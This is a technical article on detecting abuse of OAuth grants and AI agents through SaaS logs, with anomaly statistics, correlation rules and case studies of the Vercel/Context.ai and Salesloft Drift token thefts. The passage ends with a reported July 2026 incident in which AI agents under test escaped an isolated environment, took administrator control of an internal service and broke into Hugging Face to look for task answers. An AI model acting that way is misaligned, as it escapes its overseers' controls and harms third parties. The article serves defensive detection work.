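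This kind of score mostly measures how closely a grant resembles consent phishing. A genuine product from a company with poor security can score low, as an incident in April 2026 suggests.

### The Vercel and Context.ai incident

In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer product called AI Office Suite, in which AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions. Neither company has published the date of the grant.

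In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

How the intruder got in is less certain. The security company Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) treats the link to the intrusion as unconfirmed. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention an infection.

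The attacker used one of the stolen tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. According to Vercel (2026), he took over that account, then the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. He listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings such as database passwords and API keys that a program reads when it runs. Vercel found no evidence that he read the variables marked "sensitive", which it stores in a form that nobody can read back.

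The public accounts leave out how the thief got from the OAuth grant into Vercel. SlashID, an identity-security company, points out that nobody has disclosed the exact scopes, but infers that the product needed at least Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive. Those scopes would let a thief read and change documents, but not by themselves let him sign in to Vercel. Trend Micro suggests that he may have used single sign-on, passwords found in mail or files, or another connected tool.

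Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April and published the application's client ID the same day. It then searched its logs more widely, including records of who had read environment variables, and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. One customer said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel. If he is right, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before the disclosure, but his is the only such report.

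Some early accounts had the wrong dates. Trend Micro first reported that the attack began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months, then corrected this to February 2026 and about two months. Those two months run from the infection at Context.ai to Vercel's disclosure, so they don't measure how long the attacker was inside Vercel. Trend Micro also says the token was used in March, citing both companies, but neither gave a date for this.

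### What a grant alert or an inventory could have done

A rule that alerts on new consents would not have fired during the attack, because the employee had already given consent and the attacker used the resulting token.

The worked rule would probably have raised a medium alert at the time of the original grant, provided that few other Vercel employees used the product. An analyst who investigated would have found a genuine application from a real company and an employee who wanted to use it. If the analyst's task was to decide whether the grant was an attack, they would have correctly decided that it was not and recorded the alert as a false positive. But if company policy barred unapproved vendors from reading work files, the analyst would have had a reason to revoke the grant before anyone stole the token.

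The scoring system might not have raised an alert. An application that is new to the organisation and can read and change files scores five points if its publisher is verified. The threshold that suppresses alerts about the PDF tool would therefore have suppressed an alert about Context.ai as well.

A decision to accept a grant can also outlast the reasons for it. Okta lets an analyst snooze a finding about an AI agent's scopes, acknowledge it or mark it as a false positive. Okta stops displaying a finding once she acknowledges it, so she would need another way to learn if the agent's vendor was later breached.

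A company with a firm policy could block such grants. Averlon, a security company, notes that Google Workspace administrators can block every application they have not configured, and argues that this setting would have prevented the employee's authorization. Administrators would then have to review each application employees ask for, which may be a lot of work at a company that tries many AI tools.

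A company can also find problems by reviewing an inventory of its live grants. Trend Micro recommends investigating applications from vendors the company has no active business relationship with. That check could have found the Context.ai grant at any time after the employee gave it. Trend Micro also recommends revoking applications unused for 90 days, but this is less reliable against theft because the thief's requests count as use.

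There was also a warning sign in March. Context.ai had closed the product, and on 27 March Google removed its Chrome extension from the Web Store. The grant no longer had any purpose, and a team that checked its inventory against vendor news could have revoked it. The date the attacker used the token is not public, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether revoking the grant then would have been in time.

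Once Vercel had published the client ID, other companies could search for it. Wiz suggests searching Google's log for "authorize" events with that ID, then checking whether each user's token is still active. The search could miss some grants.

The first is how long the logs are kept. Many editions of Google Workspace keep OAuth logs for six months by default, according to Trend Micro. On 19 April 2026, such a log reached back only to October 2025, but the product had existed since June 2025. If an employee had connected it in its first months, the log would no longer have shown the consent, although the token might still have worked. Trend Micro suggests searching the log from February 2026 onwards, which would miss even more consents. Listing every user's live tokens avoids this problem but misses revoked grants, so a thorough search needs both the log and the token list.

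The other reason is that Context.ai had more than one client ID. Its Chrome extension used a second one, with permission to read Drive files. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security found the extension's listing and used it to identify Context.ai before Vercel had named it. In a comment quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), he explained that the extension's grant belonged to the same Google account ID as the one Vercel had published. Both client IDs begin with 110671459871. Wiz's log search uses the full first ID, so it would miss an employee who had approved only the extension. A search for the shared number would find grants to either client ID.

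### Whether grants reveal less about agents

Agrawal published his argument the day after Vercel's disclosure and called the incident the first high-profile one to validate his company's research. His main conclusion, that activity logs now matter more than grant logs, rests on several premises:

1. A grant to an agent produces the same kind of record as a grant to a fixed-purpose application.
2. The vendor's code determines what a fixed-purpose application does, but prompts and the content it reads determine what an agent does. The same scope therefore predicts less about an agent.
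3. A vendor's reputation is less informative for the same reason.
4. Two employees can use the same assistant with different tools attached, and the OAuth log cannot show the difference.

The first premise is broadly right, although names and client IDs differ. The second fairly describes ordinary use, at least for general-purpose assistants, but an agent that indexes the same folders every night is about as predictable as a backup program.

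A vendor's code does not restrict a thief who has copied its token. Someone who stole the PDF tool's token could read every file the accountant can open, although the tool itself reads only a few. The scope is therefore as good a guide to the maximum damage from a stolen token for an agent as it is for any other application.

The third premise overlooks that vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide how to store the tokens they hold, even though they cannot foresee every action their assistants will take. In the Vercel incident, the tokens leaked from the vendor's cloud environment, so the vendor's security was the most important thing to ask about.

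The fourth premise is correct, but it does little to support monitoring Google's activity logs, because those logs record requests to Google's services and don't list the other tools attached to an assistant either. To identify those tools, an analyst would need records from the laptop or the agent platform.

The incident only partly supports Agrawal's conclusion. It shows that an approved application can become dangerous long after consent, which is a good reason to monitor what applications do. But the public accounts don't suggest that an agent's unpredictable behaviour played any part, and a thief who stole equally broad tokens from the maker of a PDF tool could have carried out the same attack. Blasco told The Hacker News that the attack had not required any new AI technique. In his view, AI makes the problem worse because AI products hold many broad grants and often come from young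 companies without mature security.

Agrawal's employer also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it launched its activity-log product that same month. He argues from reasoning alone and gives no count of attacks that activity logs caught but grant logs missed.

He does accept that grant events are worth watching. There are far fewer of them than activity events, since an assistant may make thousands of requests after one consent. A small team can realistically review every new application by hand. After a break-in at a vendor, the team can use the client ID to find which employees approved the application, and the scopes to decide which services' logs to search first.

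Grant alerts are most useful against consent phishing, because the grant is itself part of the attack. But they still need to fire quickly, because a malicious application can start copying mail within seconds of the employee's approval. If the rule runs every ten minutes, the application may have ten minutes of access before an analyst has an alert to open.

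## Alerts on abnormal data access

Grant alerts miss a thief who uses a stolen token, but his requests still appear in the activity log. A rule can compare them with what the application, user or agent normally does. Such a rule can measure four things:

| Measure | What it covers | An abnormal case | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | The amount of data read | The meeting assistant reads 400 files in a day instead of 40 | The employee wants a summary of a whole project archive |
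| Breadth | The number of kinds of record | It reads sales, payroll and legal files in one morning | She is preparing a company-wide budget |
| Novelty | Access to something for the first time | It opens the payroll folder, which it has never done before | She has joined a new project |
| Sequence | The order of the calls | It lists all folders, counts the files, then downloads them | A backup tool is making its first copy |

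Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to the logs of its customer-record software, describes a fictional employee, Emma Martin, who plans to join another company. Her account normally reads about 99 rows a day, but one day it reads 4,151 (volume). She also switches from the list of her own contacts to the list of everyone's (breadth) and opens support cases for the first time (novelty). A fourth alert concerns the speed of her requests, which is volume over a shorter window, and no alert concerns their order. Salesforce suggests adding such findings into one weighted score, so that the analyst has a single alert to open.

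A volume alert can count API calls, rows or bytes. The website Salesforce Ben describes a free Salesforce log with one entry per API call, which is enough to count calls. Counting rows or bytes is safer where the log records them, because one call can fetch a single record or start an export of a million.

### Three ways to judge volume

Suppose the assistant reads these numbers of files over ten working days:

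40, 25, 45, 30, 50, **840**, 35, 40, 55, 40

On the sixth day the employee asked it to summarise an archive. A rule could judge the eleventh day in three ways:

- **Fixed threshold:** alert if the assistant reads more than 500 files.
- **Mean and standard deviation:** subtract the mean from the day's count, divide by the standard deviation, and alert if the score is above 3.
- **Median:** subtract the median, divide by 1.4826 × MAD, and alert if the score is above 3. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the daily counts from their own median. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives the factor of 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

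Without the archive job, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 9.4, so the second rule would fire above 68 files. The job raises the mean to 120, more than the assistant read on any ordinary day, and the standard deviation to 253, so the rule fires only above 879 files. The median stays at 40, and the third rule's threshold rises only from 62 to 73 files.

Here are three possible eleventh days:

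| Files read on day 11 | Fixed threshold | Mean score, archive job left out | Mean score, archive job included | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, before a board meeting | No alert | 4.3, alert | −0.2, no alert | 3.6, alert |
| 400, by a thief with the token | No alert | 38.5, alert | 1.1, no alert | 32.4, alert |
| 840, for a second archive | Alert | 85.5, alert | 2.8, no alert | 71.9, alert |

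The median rule flags the theft, but it also produces two false positives. A team could remove the first by requiring at least 200 files as well as a high score. The second archive job is harder to exclude because it is larger than the theft, and daily counts alone cannot show which of the two was harmless.

An outlier can also lower its own score. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that an outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. If a rule's *n*-day baseline includes the day being scored, the highest possible score is (*n* − 1)/√*n*. For ten days that is 2.85, so a rule with a threshold of 3 could never fire, however many files a thief took. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that the maximum is even lower when there are several outliers. With two equally large outliers in ten days, it is about 1.9.

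If an agent reads exactly five files every day, the standard deviation and the MAD are both zero, so calculating the score means dividing by zero. Salesforce's sample code gives such an account a score of 0, so its volume check would not fire even if the agent read every record in the company. Setting a minimum value for either measure avoids this.

Time of day matters too, because many large jobs run on a schedule. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a technology company with 200 employees. His detectors missed 39 large data thefts that were visible in only one log. He then added baselines of the amount read for each account, table and hour of the day, which found 29 of the 39 without adding false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts carried out by copying data between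 sites. Canale added the hourly baselines after he saw what the system missed, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect new kinds of theft.

### Novelty and sequence

Novelty rules, like grant alerts, fire the first time something is seen, but they run on a log with many more events. When Canale ran his novelty rules on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they fired 32,000 times a day, mostly because people legitimately log in to machines they haven't used before. An assistant that searches a company's files will also keep opening documents that are new to it. Novelty rules are more useful for broader categories, such as a new folder or type of record, but they would then miss a thief who reads only the usual types.

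Sequence rules can be even noisier. In Canale's simulation, one detector learned which events usually followed an account's or device's previous two and flagged anything else. It found 58% of the attacks but raised 14,000 false positives a day, about one for every 30 events. Baselines of novelty and volume found 56% with 317 false positives a day, which is still too many for a small team.

The order of tool calls is a better guide when an agent always does the same job. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned the normal order for two agents with fixed workflows, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. It then used a language model to check whether each step made sense given the ones before it. With the best model, precision and recall were both about 0.96 for the hospital agent. The published accuracy figures imply that half the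 test sequences were abnormal, so precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had altered, a recall of 94%, but this doesn't show how many normal runs it would have flagged.

Comparing whole sequences of calls is too strict for most agents. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact matching treats two runs as different if one contains a single extra action. An assistant that repeats a failed search would count as abnormal. A rule also needs a record of the calls, and according to *ChainWatch* (2026), the MCP specification doesn't require logging them. The SOC may have to reconstruct the order from the logs of the services the agent used.

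### Can agents be baselined?

All these measures except the fixed threshold assume that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Security vendors argue that it does for agents. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at Securonix, describes an agent that summarises a few documents for one team and over time settles into familiar repositories, a known group of users and a predictable set of tools, so a change deserves attention. Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026), adds that each agent needs its own baseline, because an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. or contact dozens of services within seconds, and either would look suspicious in a person. Both companies sell behavioural analytics, and both articles rely on plausible examples.

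Agrawal's point that prompts determine what an assistant does also counts against baselines, but he applies it only to per-application baselines. He recommends per-user and per-agent baselines instead, a recommendation that suits his employer's product.

The order in which an agent uses its tools may be easier to baseline than the data it accesses. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools for mail, calendars and contacts. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, tool order averaged 0.87 and the arguments passed to the tools averaged 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the scores fell to 0.79 for order and 0.52 for arguments. Arguments include search terms and dates, which largely determine the records an agent reads.

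These scores are a rough guide. Yagubyan counted "Alice" and "alice" as different arguments even if both found the same contact, which makes the agents look less consistent than they were. But every run began with the same prompt, and employees rarely repeat themselves word for word, so agents may be less consistent in everyday use. The models date from the time of GPT-4.1, and current ones may behave differently.

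In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 runs by six coding agents to see whether an agent keeps the same habits across tasks. The agent based on the largest Llama model scored 0.35 for consistency when it repeated a task but 0.07 across different tasks. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. However, these scores compare the features that predicted success in each run. When they compared the features themselves, such as the number of steps and the share of searches, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks. A detection rule would use the features themselves, so the large gap between agents in the first scores may matter little to a SOC.

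Which baselines are useful therefore depends on the agent's job. An agent that indexes the same folders every night can have a useful baseline for all four measures. For a general-purpose assistant, a team can probably establish a normal volume range and some common tool sequences, but the files it opens will vary too much for access to a new one to mean much.

A company may create an agent for one task and delete it an hour later, before it builds up a history. Even a permanent agent has no baseline on its first day. A vendor can also replace the model behind an assistant, which may change the behaviour of every user's assistant at once. Without enough history, a team has to rely on fixed thresholds or comparison with similar agents.

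Microsoft Entra keeps baselines for individual agents and flags an agent that uses unfamiliar resources or signs in more often than usual. Both checks run after the event, so they cannot stop a fast export. The sign-in check can also miss a large export, because an agent can copy thousands of files after signing in once.

Another approach, which needs no history, is to compare a session with what the user asked for. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber. The system collects prompts, reasoning and tool calls from coding agents on employees' computers. One model screens each session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones with access to company policies and the tools' source code. If a user asks for a summary of a ticket and the agent reads her login keys, the mismatch is clear even on the agent's first day. In the developers' own test of 302 tasks, the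 system found 67% of the 42 attacks and raised no false positives on the other 260. Because the system depends on records from the employee's computer, it would have no session to examine if a thief used a stolen token elsewhere.

### Baselines per application, user or agent

A team that does use baselines has to decide whose history to keep:

| Baseline for | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
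| Each application | Builds up quickly, because it combines all users | A theft from one user is small compared with the total |
| Each user | Reflects the person's job, even if she changes assistant | Mixes her own clicks with the activity of her agents |
| Each agent, or each pair of user and application | Shows changes in one agent's behaviour most clearly | Builds up slowly, and needs an identifier in the logs |

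If 200 employees use the meeting assistant and each one's assistant reads 40 files a day, they read 8,000 files a day in total. A thief who takes 400 files from one employee in a day raises that total by only 5%, but he reads ten times as much as her assistant normally does. A baseline that also counts the files she opens herself will make the theft less noticeable if she sometimes opens 300 in her browser.

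For short-lived agents, a team could use the combined history of all instances from one Microsoft blueprint as a baseline for a new instance. This makes sense only if the instances do similar work.

Per-application baselines still work for an integration that connects through one account and serves the whole company. Salesforce describes activity on such accounts as steady around the clock, with predictable spikes that a team can filter out.

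### When the intruder is part of the baseline

A baseline is misleading if a thief was already active during the period used to calculate it. Suppose the archive job in the ten-day series had instead been a theft of 400 files. The rule based on the mean would then fire only above 419 files, so a second theft of the same size would raise no alert. The median rule would still fire above 73 files. But if the thief had been active on six of the ten days, the median would reflect the thief's activity, and that rule would fail too.

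Many products update their baselines continuously. LogRhythm says that in its user scores, today's anomalous activity becomes part of tomorrow's baseline. This helps when someone changes jobs, because the alerts stop without any action from the SOC, but they can also stop for a thief who continues for long enough. A thief can also stay within the baseline from the start. On days when the assistant reads 40 files, the thief could take another 30 and stay below the median rule's limit, or 600 files over 20 such days.

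A detector trained while an intruder is active may still catch him. *Cyber Anomaly Detection Using Graph-node Role-dynamics* (2018) argues that a detector learns as normal only the methods it has encountered. If the intruder is still exploring during the learning period, his later data export may stand out, as may the sudden drop in activity if he leaves.

How much attacks in the training data weaken a detector also depends on its design. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on sensor data from a water-treatment testbed, adding attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the supposedly normal training data. Detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours deteriorated most, while several others stayed relatively stable. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how much it would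 deteriorate. The ranking may not carry over to file access, which is very different from sensor readings. A team can run the same kind of test on its own detectors by adding records of an invented theft to its baseline data.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a Salesloft chatbot that talks to visitors on businesses' websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce through OAuth. In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy Salesforce records from hundreds of companies. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker mainly wanted passwords and access keys to use in further attacks.

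Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, was one of the victims and published a timeline of the theft to the second. The thief took the text of its customer support cases from Salesforce. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them all, although it had found no suspicious activity involving them.

The table matches each step with a measure that could have flagged it. Times are in UTC, and the fourth column shows how long before the export began the warning could have come.

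| Time | What the thief did | Possible measure | Warning | Normal work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed all types of record | Novelty of the address and of the request | 4 days 13 hours | An integration lists record types after an update |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them | Novelty; volume, if the rule measures response size | 3 days 16 hours | An integration starts to copy a new field |
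| 14 August, 00:17 to 04:34 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, then queried the history of support teams | Breadth | 3 days 11 hours | A team estimates the size of a data migration |
| 14 August, 11:09 | Read details of the organisation and its users, then checked the API limits | Breadth and sequence | 3 days | A program checks its limits before a large job |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | Sequence | 16 hours | A program checks that its copy is complete |
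| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a different address | Novelty | 33 seconds | A vendor moves to another cloud provider |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the cases in bulk | Volume | None | A backup runs |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job | Sequence | None | A program tidies up after a finished job |

The export took 3 minutes 22 seconds, so a volume rule that ran every ten minutes would most likely have fired after it had finished. A rule that counted requests might not have fired at all, because the thief used a single bulk job. Salesforce's documentation describes an anomaly score from 0 to 100 for how much a user's API activity differs from usual. Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent* says this feature requires a paid add-on, and the company's guide warns that anomaly events can take hours to appear.

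The first login was the earliest chance to detect the thief. If Drift always connected from the same few IP addresses, an alert on new ones would have given more than four days' warning. But the thief's address belonged to Amazon's cloud, which many software vendors also use, and Cloudflare hasn't published the addresses Drift normally used. If those addresses changed often, the alert would have produced frequent false positives.

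The range of record types queried was a later but perhaps more distinctive sign. A rule could fire when an integration queries, within a day, three types of record that it hasn't queried in the past month. If Drift normally read only accounts, contacts and cases, this rule would have fired at 11:09 on 14 August, three days before the export, because the thief had by then queried users, the history of support teams and the organisation's details. If Drift also read users regularly, only two types would have been new, and the rule would not have fired. The rule would also need to check the queries themselves, because a request for a count returns only a number and barely changes the volume of data read.

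A careful backup program might take the same steps in the same order as the thief, who listed the records, counted them, checked the limits, exported the data and deleted the job. Canale and Soulis found ordinary scripts that behaved like agents, and a SOC can similarly find ordinary integrations that behave like this thief. Cloudflare believes he checked the limits to avoid detection, which is plausible, but legitimate programs check them so that their requests aren't refused. The steps were also spread over five days, so a sequence rule with a one-hour window would have missed the connection between most of them.

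This reconstruction relies on hindsight and doesn't show how any deployed rule performed. Cloudflare's account mentions no alert for any of these steps. Cloudflare began responding on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Salesloft had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August and published a notice, but Cloudflare did not yet know that it was affected. Without a record of Drift's ordinary activity, outsiders can't calculate how many false positives each measure would have caused in the months before the theft.

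### What indicators add afterwards

On 26 August, nine days after the export from Cloudflare, Larsen and colleagues published four client names and 20 network addresses that the thief had used, so other companies could search their logs for them.

Two of the addresses appear in Cloudflare's timeline. A search for the one used in the export would find the activity on 17 August but miss all the earlier visits. A search for the other would find the first login on 12 August. The remaining 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Many people share them, so a match doesn't identify this thief. A match is still worth investigating when the request uses a chatbot's token, because a vendor's server has little reason to connect through Tor.

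The client names come from the user-agent string and vary much more in value:

| Client name | Google's label | Who else might send it |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0 | Malicious | Probably very few others |
| Salesforce-CLI/1.0 | Malicious | Possibly developers, since Cloudflare describes it as Salesforce's command-line tool |
| python-requests/2.32.4 | None | Anyone whose Python script uses this version of the Requests library |
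| Python/3.11 aiohttp/3.12.15 | None | Anyone whose Python script uses these versions |

An indicator is strong evidence if it is common in attacks and rare otherwise. The name python-requests is common in both attacks and normal traffic, because Requests is a popular library for fetching data over the web and sends this name unless the programmer changes it. If 15 of a company's 60 integrations use the library with its default name, a search for that name would return all 15, even if the thief had never accessed the company's systems. The thief could also avoid the search by changing one line of his script.

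The same name can be more useful when compared with the application's history. The first request from python-requests would have been a good reason to investigate if Drift's token had always arrived with a different client name, but the name would have added nothing if Salesloft's own servers also used the library.

An analyst who searches for TruffleHog without limiting the dates may also find her colleagues' response to the incident. Cloudflare lists this open-source program, which searches for passwords and keys, because the thief used it on 9 August to test a customer's Cloudflare token. Larsen and colleagues recommend that victims run it on their own data.

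The thief may find it harder to change his queries than his client name, and his queries were similar at different victims. Cloudflare and Google (Larsen and colleagues) each published a query for the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, with the same columns in the same order. One version contains "IsActive = true" and the other "IsActive = :x", probably because the logs recorded the value differently. An analyst who searched Cloudflare's log for Google's exact text would have missed the query, so searching for the list of columns and the sort order is safer.

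## Linking events across several systems

Suppose the meeting assistant reads 400 files in Google Drive and then posts to a chat channel with outside members. Google logs the reads and the chat service logs the post, so neither log contains both events. Each event could be routine on its own. To get one alert for both, the SOC needs correlation, which joins events from different logs that share an identity, a token or a time window.

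### How a log platform joins events

The platform goes through five steps:

1. It puts the events in a common format.
2. It matches identities. The employee may be an email address in Google's log and a member number in the chat service's log, so the team keeps a table that links the two. It needs a similar table for applications, because each service gives the assistant a different client ID.
3. It compares the events on a joining key, which is a value they must share, such as the user.
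4. It keeps the events that fall within a time window, such as 24 hours.
5. It tests the remaining events. A sequence rule requires certain events in a certain order. A risk score gives each event points and raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold.

Mistakes in step 2 are easy to overlook. If nobody adds a new employee to the table, her events never join, and the rule produces no error.

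The choice of joining key matters most, and every key breaks in some circumstances:

| Joining key | Works well when | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|
| User | Each person and each agent has a separate account | Several integrations share one service account |
| Client ID | An application has one ID | The vendor uses several IDs, as Context.ai did, or the events come from different services |
| Token ID | Every log records it | A log leaves it out, or the application renews its token |
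| Session | All the activity follows one sign-in | An agent starts a new session for each task |
| Network address | The application always connects from the same few addresses | The vendor changes cloud provider, or a thief uses his own computer |

A join key that is too broad links unrelated events. If a backup tool and a sales tool share a service account, joining on that account can make the backup tool's nightly copy and the sales tool's email to a customer look like one theft. Attacks can also be split into harmless-looking pieces if the key is too narrow. An agent that runs for a day on hourly tokens has about 24 token IDs, so a rule that joins on token ID would examine each hour separately.

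Graeber could join his three Microsoft records with confidence because they had the same token ID. Google and the chat service issue separate tokens, so a rule that covers both usually has to join on the user and the application. This weaker evidence shows that the same assistant read the files and posted the message for the same employee, but not that the message contained anything from the files.

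### Time windows and late logs

Every event has a time when it happened and a later time when it reached the log platform. Suppose an employee approves an application at 9.00 and the application starts reading files at 9.04. If the read events arrive at 9.06 and the consent event arrives at 9.40, a rule that follows the order of arrival will place the reads before the consent and won't match. The rule should use the time each event happened and search the same period more than once, so that it can still match when a late event arrives. Even then, the alert would come at least 34 minutes after the first reads reached the platform.

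Detection products can fall behind too. Pingoru's *Obsidian Security incident* (2025) reports that streaming detections at Obsidian Security, which monitors SaaS applications for other businesses, lagged for some customers in July 2025. The incident lasted just over 26 hours. A sequence rule that searched only the latest 24 hours could have missed events that arrived during a delay that long.

A longer window allows for delays and catches slower attackers, such as the Drift attacker, who spread the steps over five days. It also includes more unrelated, harmless events. In a month, an ordinary employee may well connect a new application, ask for a large summary and send files to a customer.

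### One rule in two versions

The rule below links a new OAuth grant, a first bulk read and an outbound transfer. It has a sequence version and a score version, and all its numbers are illustrative.

```
name:      New grant, bulk read, data sent outside
sources:   Google OAuth log, Drive log, mail log, chat log
join on:   user and application, using the identity tables

signals:
    grant      this user's first consent to the application,
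               with any of SENSITIVE_SCOPES
    read       more than 300 files in 10 minutes, for the
               first time by this user and application
    transfer   an email, message or file share that reaches
               someone outside the company
    address    an established application connects from a
               network it has not used in the past 90 days

sequence version:
    alert if grant, then read, then transfer, within 24 hours

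score version:
    grant = 2, read = 3, transfer = 3, address = 3
    count each signal once
    alert if the total over 7 days is 6 or more
```

The grant signal includes more grants than the earlier consent rule, which ignored applications that other employees already used. The team can include more here because a grant can't raise an alert by itself. The score counts each signal once because a single download can appear in both the OAuth log and the Drive log, and its points would otherwise be added twice.

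The two versions give different results on the same invented events:

| Case | Events | Sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookalike assistant steals files | Grant on Monday at 9.00, read at 9.04, transfer at 9.20 | Alert | 8, alert |
| A genuine assistant on its first day | Grant on Monday at 10.00, read at 10.10, transfer at 14.00 | Alert | 8, alert |
| A patient thief with a malicious application | Grant on Monday, read on Thursday, transfer on Friday | No alert | 8, alert |
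| A thief with an old assistant's token | New address and read on Tuesday | No alert | 6, alert |
| A vendor moves servers in the week of an archive job | New address on Monday, read on Wednesday | No alert | 6, alert |

The sequence version misses two of the three thefts. The patient thief takes longer than its time window, and the thief with the stolen token needs no new grant. When he reads a file through Google's API, the contents go straight to his own computer. The logs may therefore never show a separate transfer out of the company, and any rule that requires one will miss the theft.

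The score catches all three thefts but also raises two false positives. Raising the threshold to seven would remove the false positive about the vendor's servers, but it would also remove the alert on the stolen token, because both cases have the same signals and total. To tell them apart, an analyst would need information the rule doesn't use, such as a notice from the vendor about its new addresses.

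A score may not give an earlier warning either. If Drift's address on 12 August was new to Cloudflare, the score would have stayed at three points for more than four days and reached six only when the thief exported the support cases.

An analyst can usually understand a sequence alert faster because it shows what happened and in what order. She can learn little from a total of eight points unless the alert also lists the events behind it.

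### Whether combining signals removes false positives

Security companies often present correlation as the answer to noisy alerts. According to DQ Channels, CrowdStrike's product for investigating agents combines evidence from laptops, identity systems, SaaS applications, clouds and networks, which helps to separate threats from noise, but the article gives no false-positive rate. The arithmetic behind such claims holds only under a condition that AI agents often fail to meet.

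The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 10,000 active pairs of user and application each day. Signal A, a new grant, fires on 1% of them, or 100 pairs. Signal B, a first bulk read, fires on 0.5%, or 50 pairs. If the signals are independent, the number of pairs that trigger both is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 a day.

Two separate rules would raise 150 alerts a day, and the combined rule would raise one every two days.

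Independence here means that a pair with a new grant is no more likely than any other pair to make a first bulk read. That is plainly false for a legitimate agent. When an employee connects an assistant, it may index her files within minutes, so one harmless decision causes both signals. The general formula replaces the overall rate of B with P(B | A), the share of A's pairs that also trigger B:

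pairs that trigger both = 10,000 × P(A) × P(B | A).

If B fires on 30% of the pairs that trigger A, both fire on 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 30 pairs a day, which is 60 times the earlier figure. B still fires on 50 pairs a day in total, but 30 of them now have a new grant.

Adding a third signal has the same problem. Suppose outward transfers occur in 0.2% of pairs. If the signals were independent, all three would coincide about once in 1,000 days. But if a fifth of the newly connected assistants that index files also post to a channel with outside members on the same day, all three will coincide six times a day.

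Combining the signals still cuts daily alerts from 150 to 30, which is worthwhile. But most of the remaining 30 are probably new assistants doing what their users asked, and those are the cases the team most wanted to remove. A second signal is more useful if connecting an agent doesn't normally trigger it, such as requests from a network outside the vendor's published range. If 2% of new grants triggered that signal, the team would have two alerts a day. The team can estimate the overlap for its own signals by counting how many of A's pairs also triggered B in a month of its logs.

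Requiring several signals also lowers recall. If 90% of attacks trigger signal A and 80% of those also trigger signal B, a rule that requires both catches 72% of attacks. Slow attacks or missing logs will reduce that further.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped that environment and went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tasks.

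Each company had logs that the other lacked. This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's publications. Times are in UTC.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alert reports a scan of the research network; responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | |
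| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages; responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | |
| 11 July | | At 04:38 the agents obtain internal data for the first time |
| 13 July | | The security team cuts network access; the last recovered action is at 14:14 |
| 16 July | | The company discloses an intrusion by an AI agent and says it doesn't know which model was behind it |
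| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports unusual identity-related requests; responders start to stop the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and reports them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### What OpenAI could have joined

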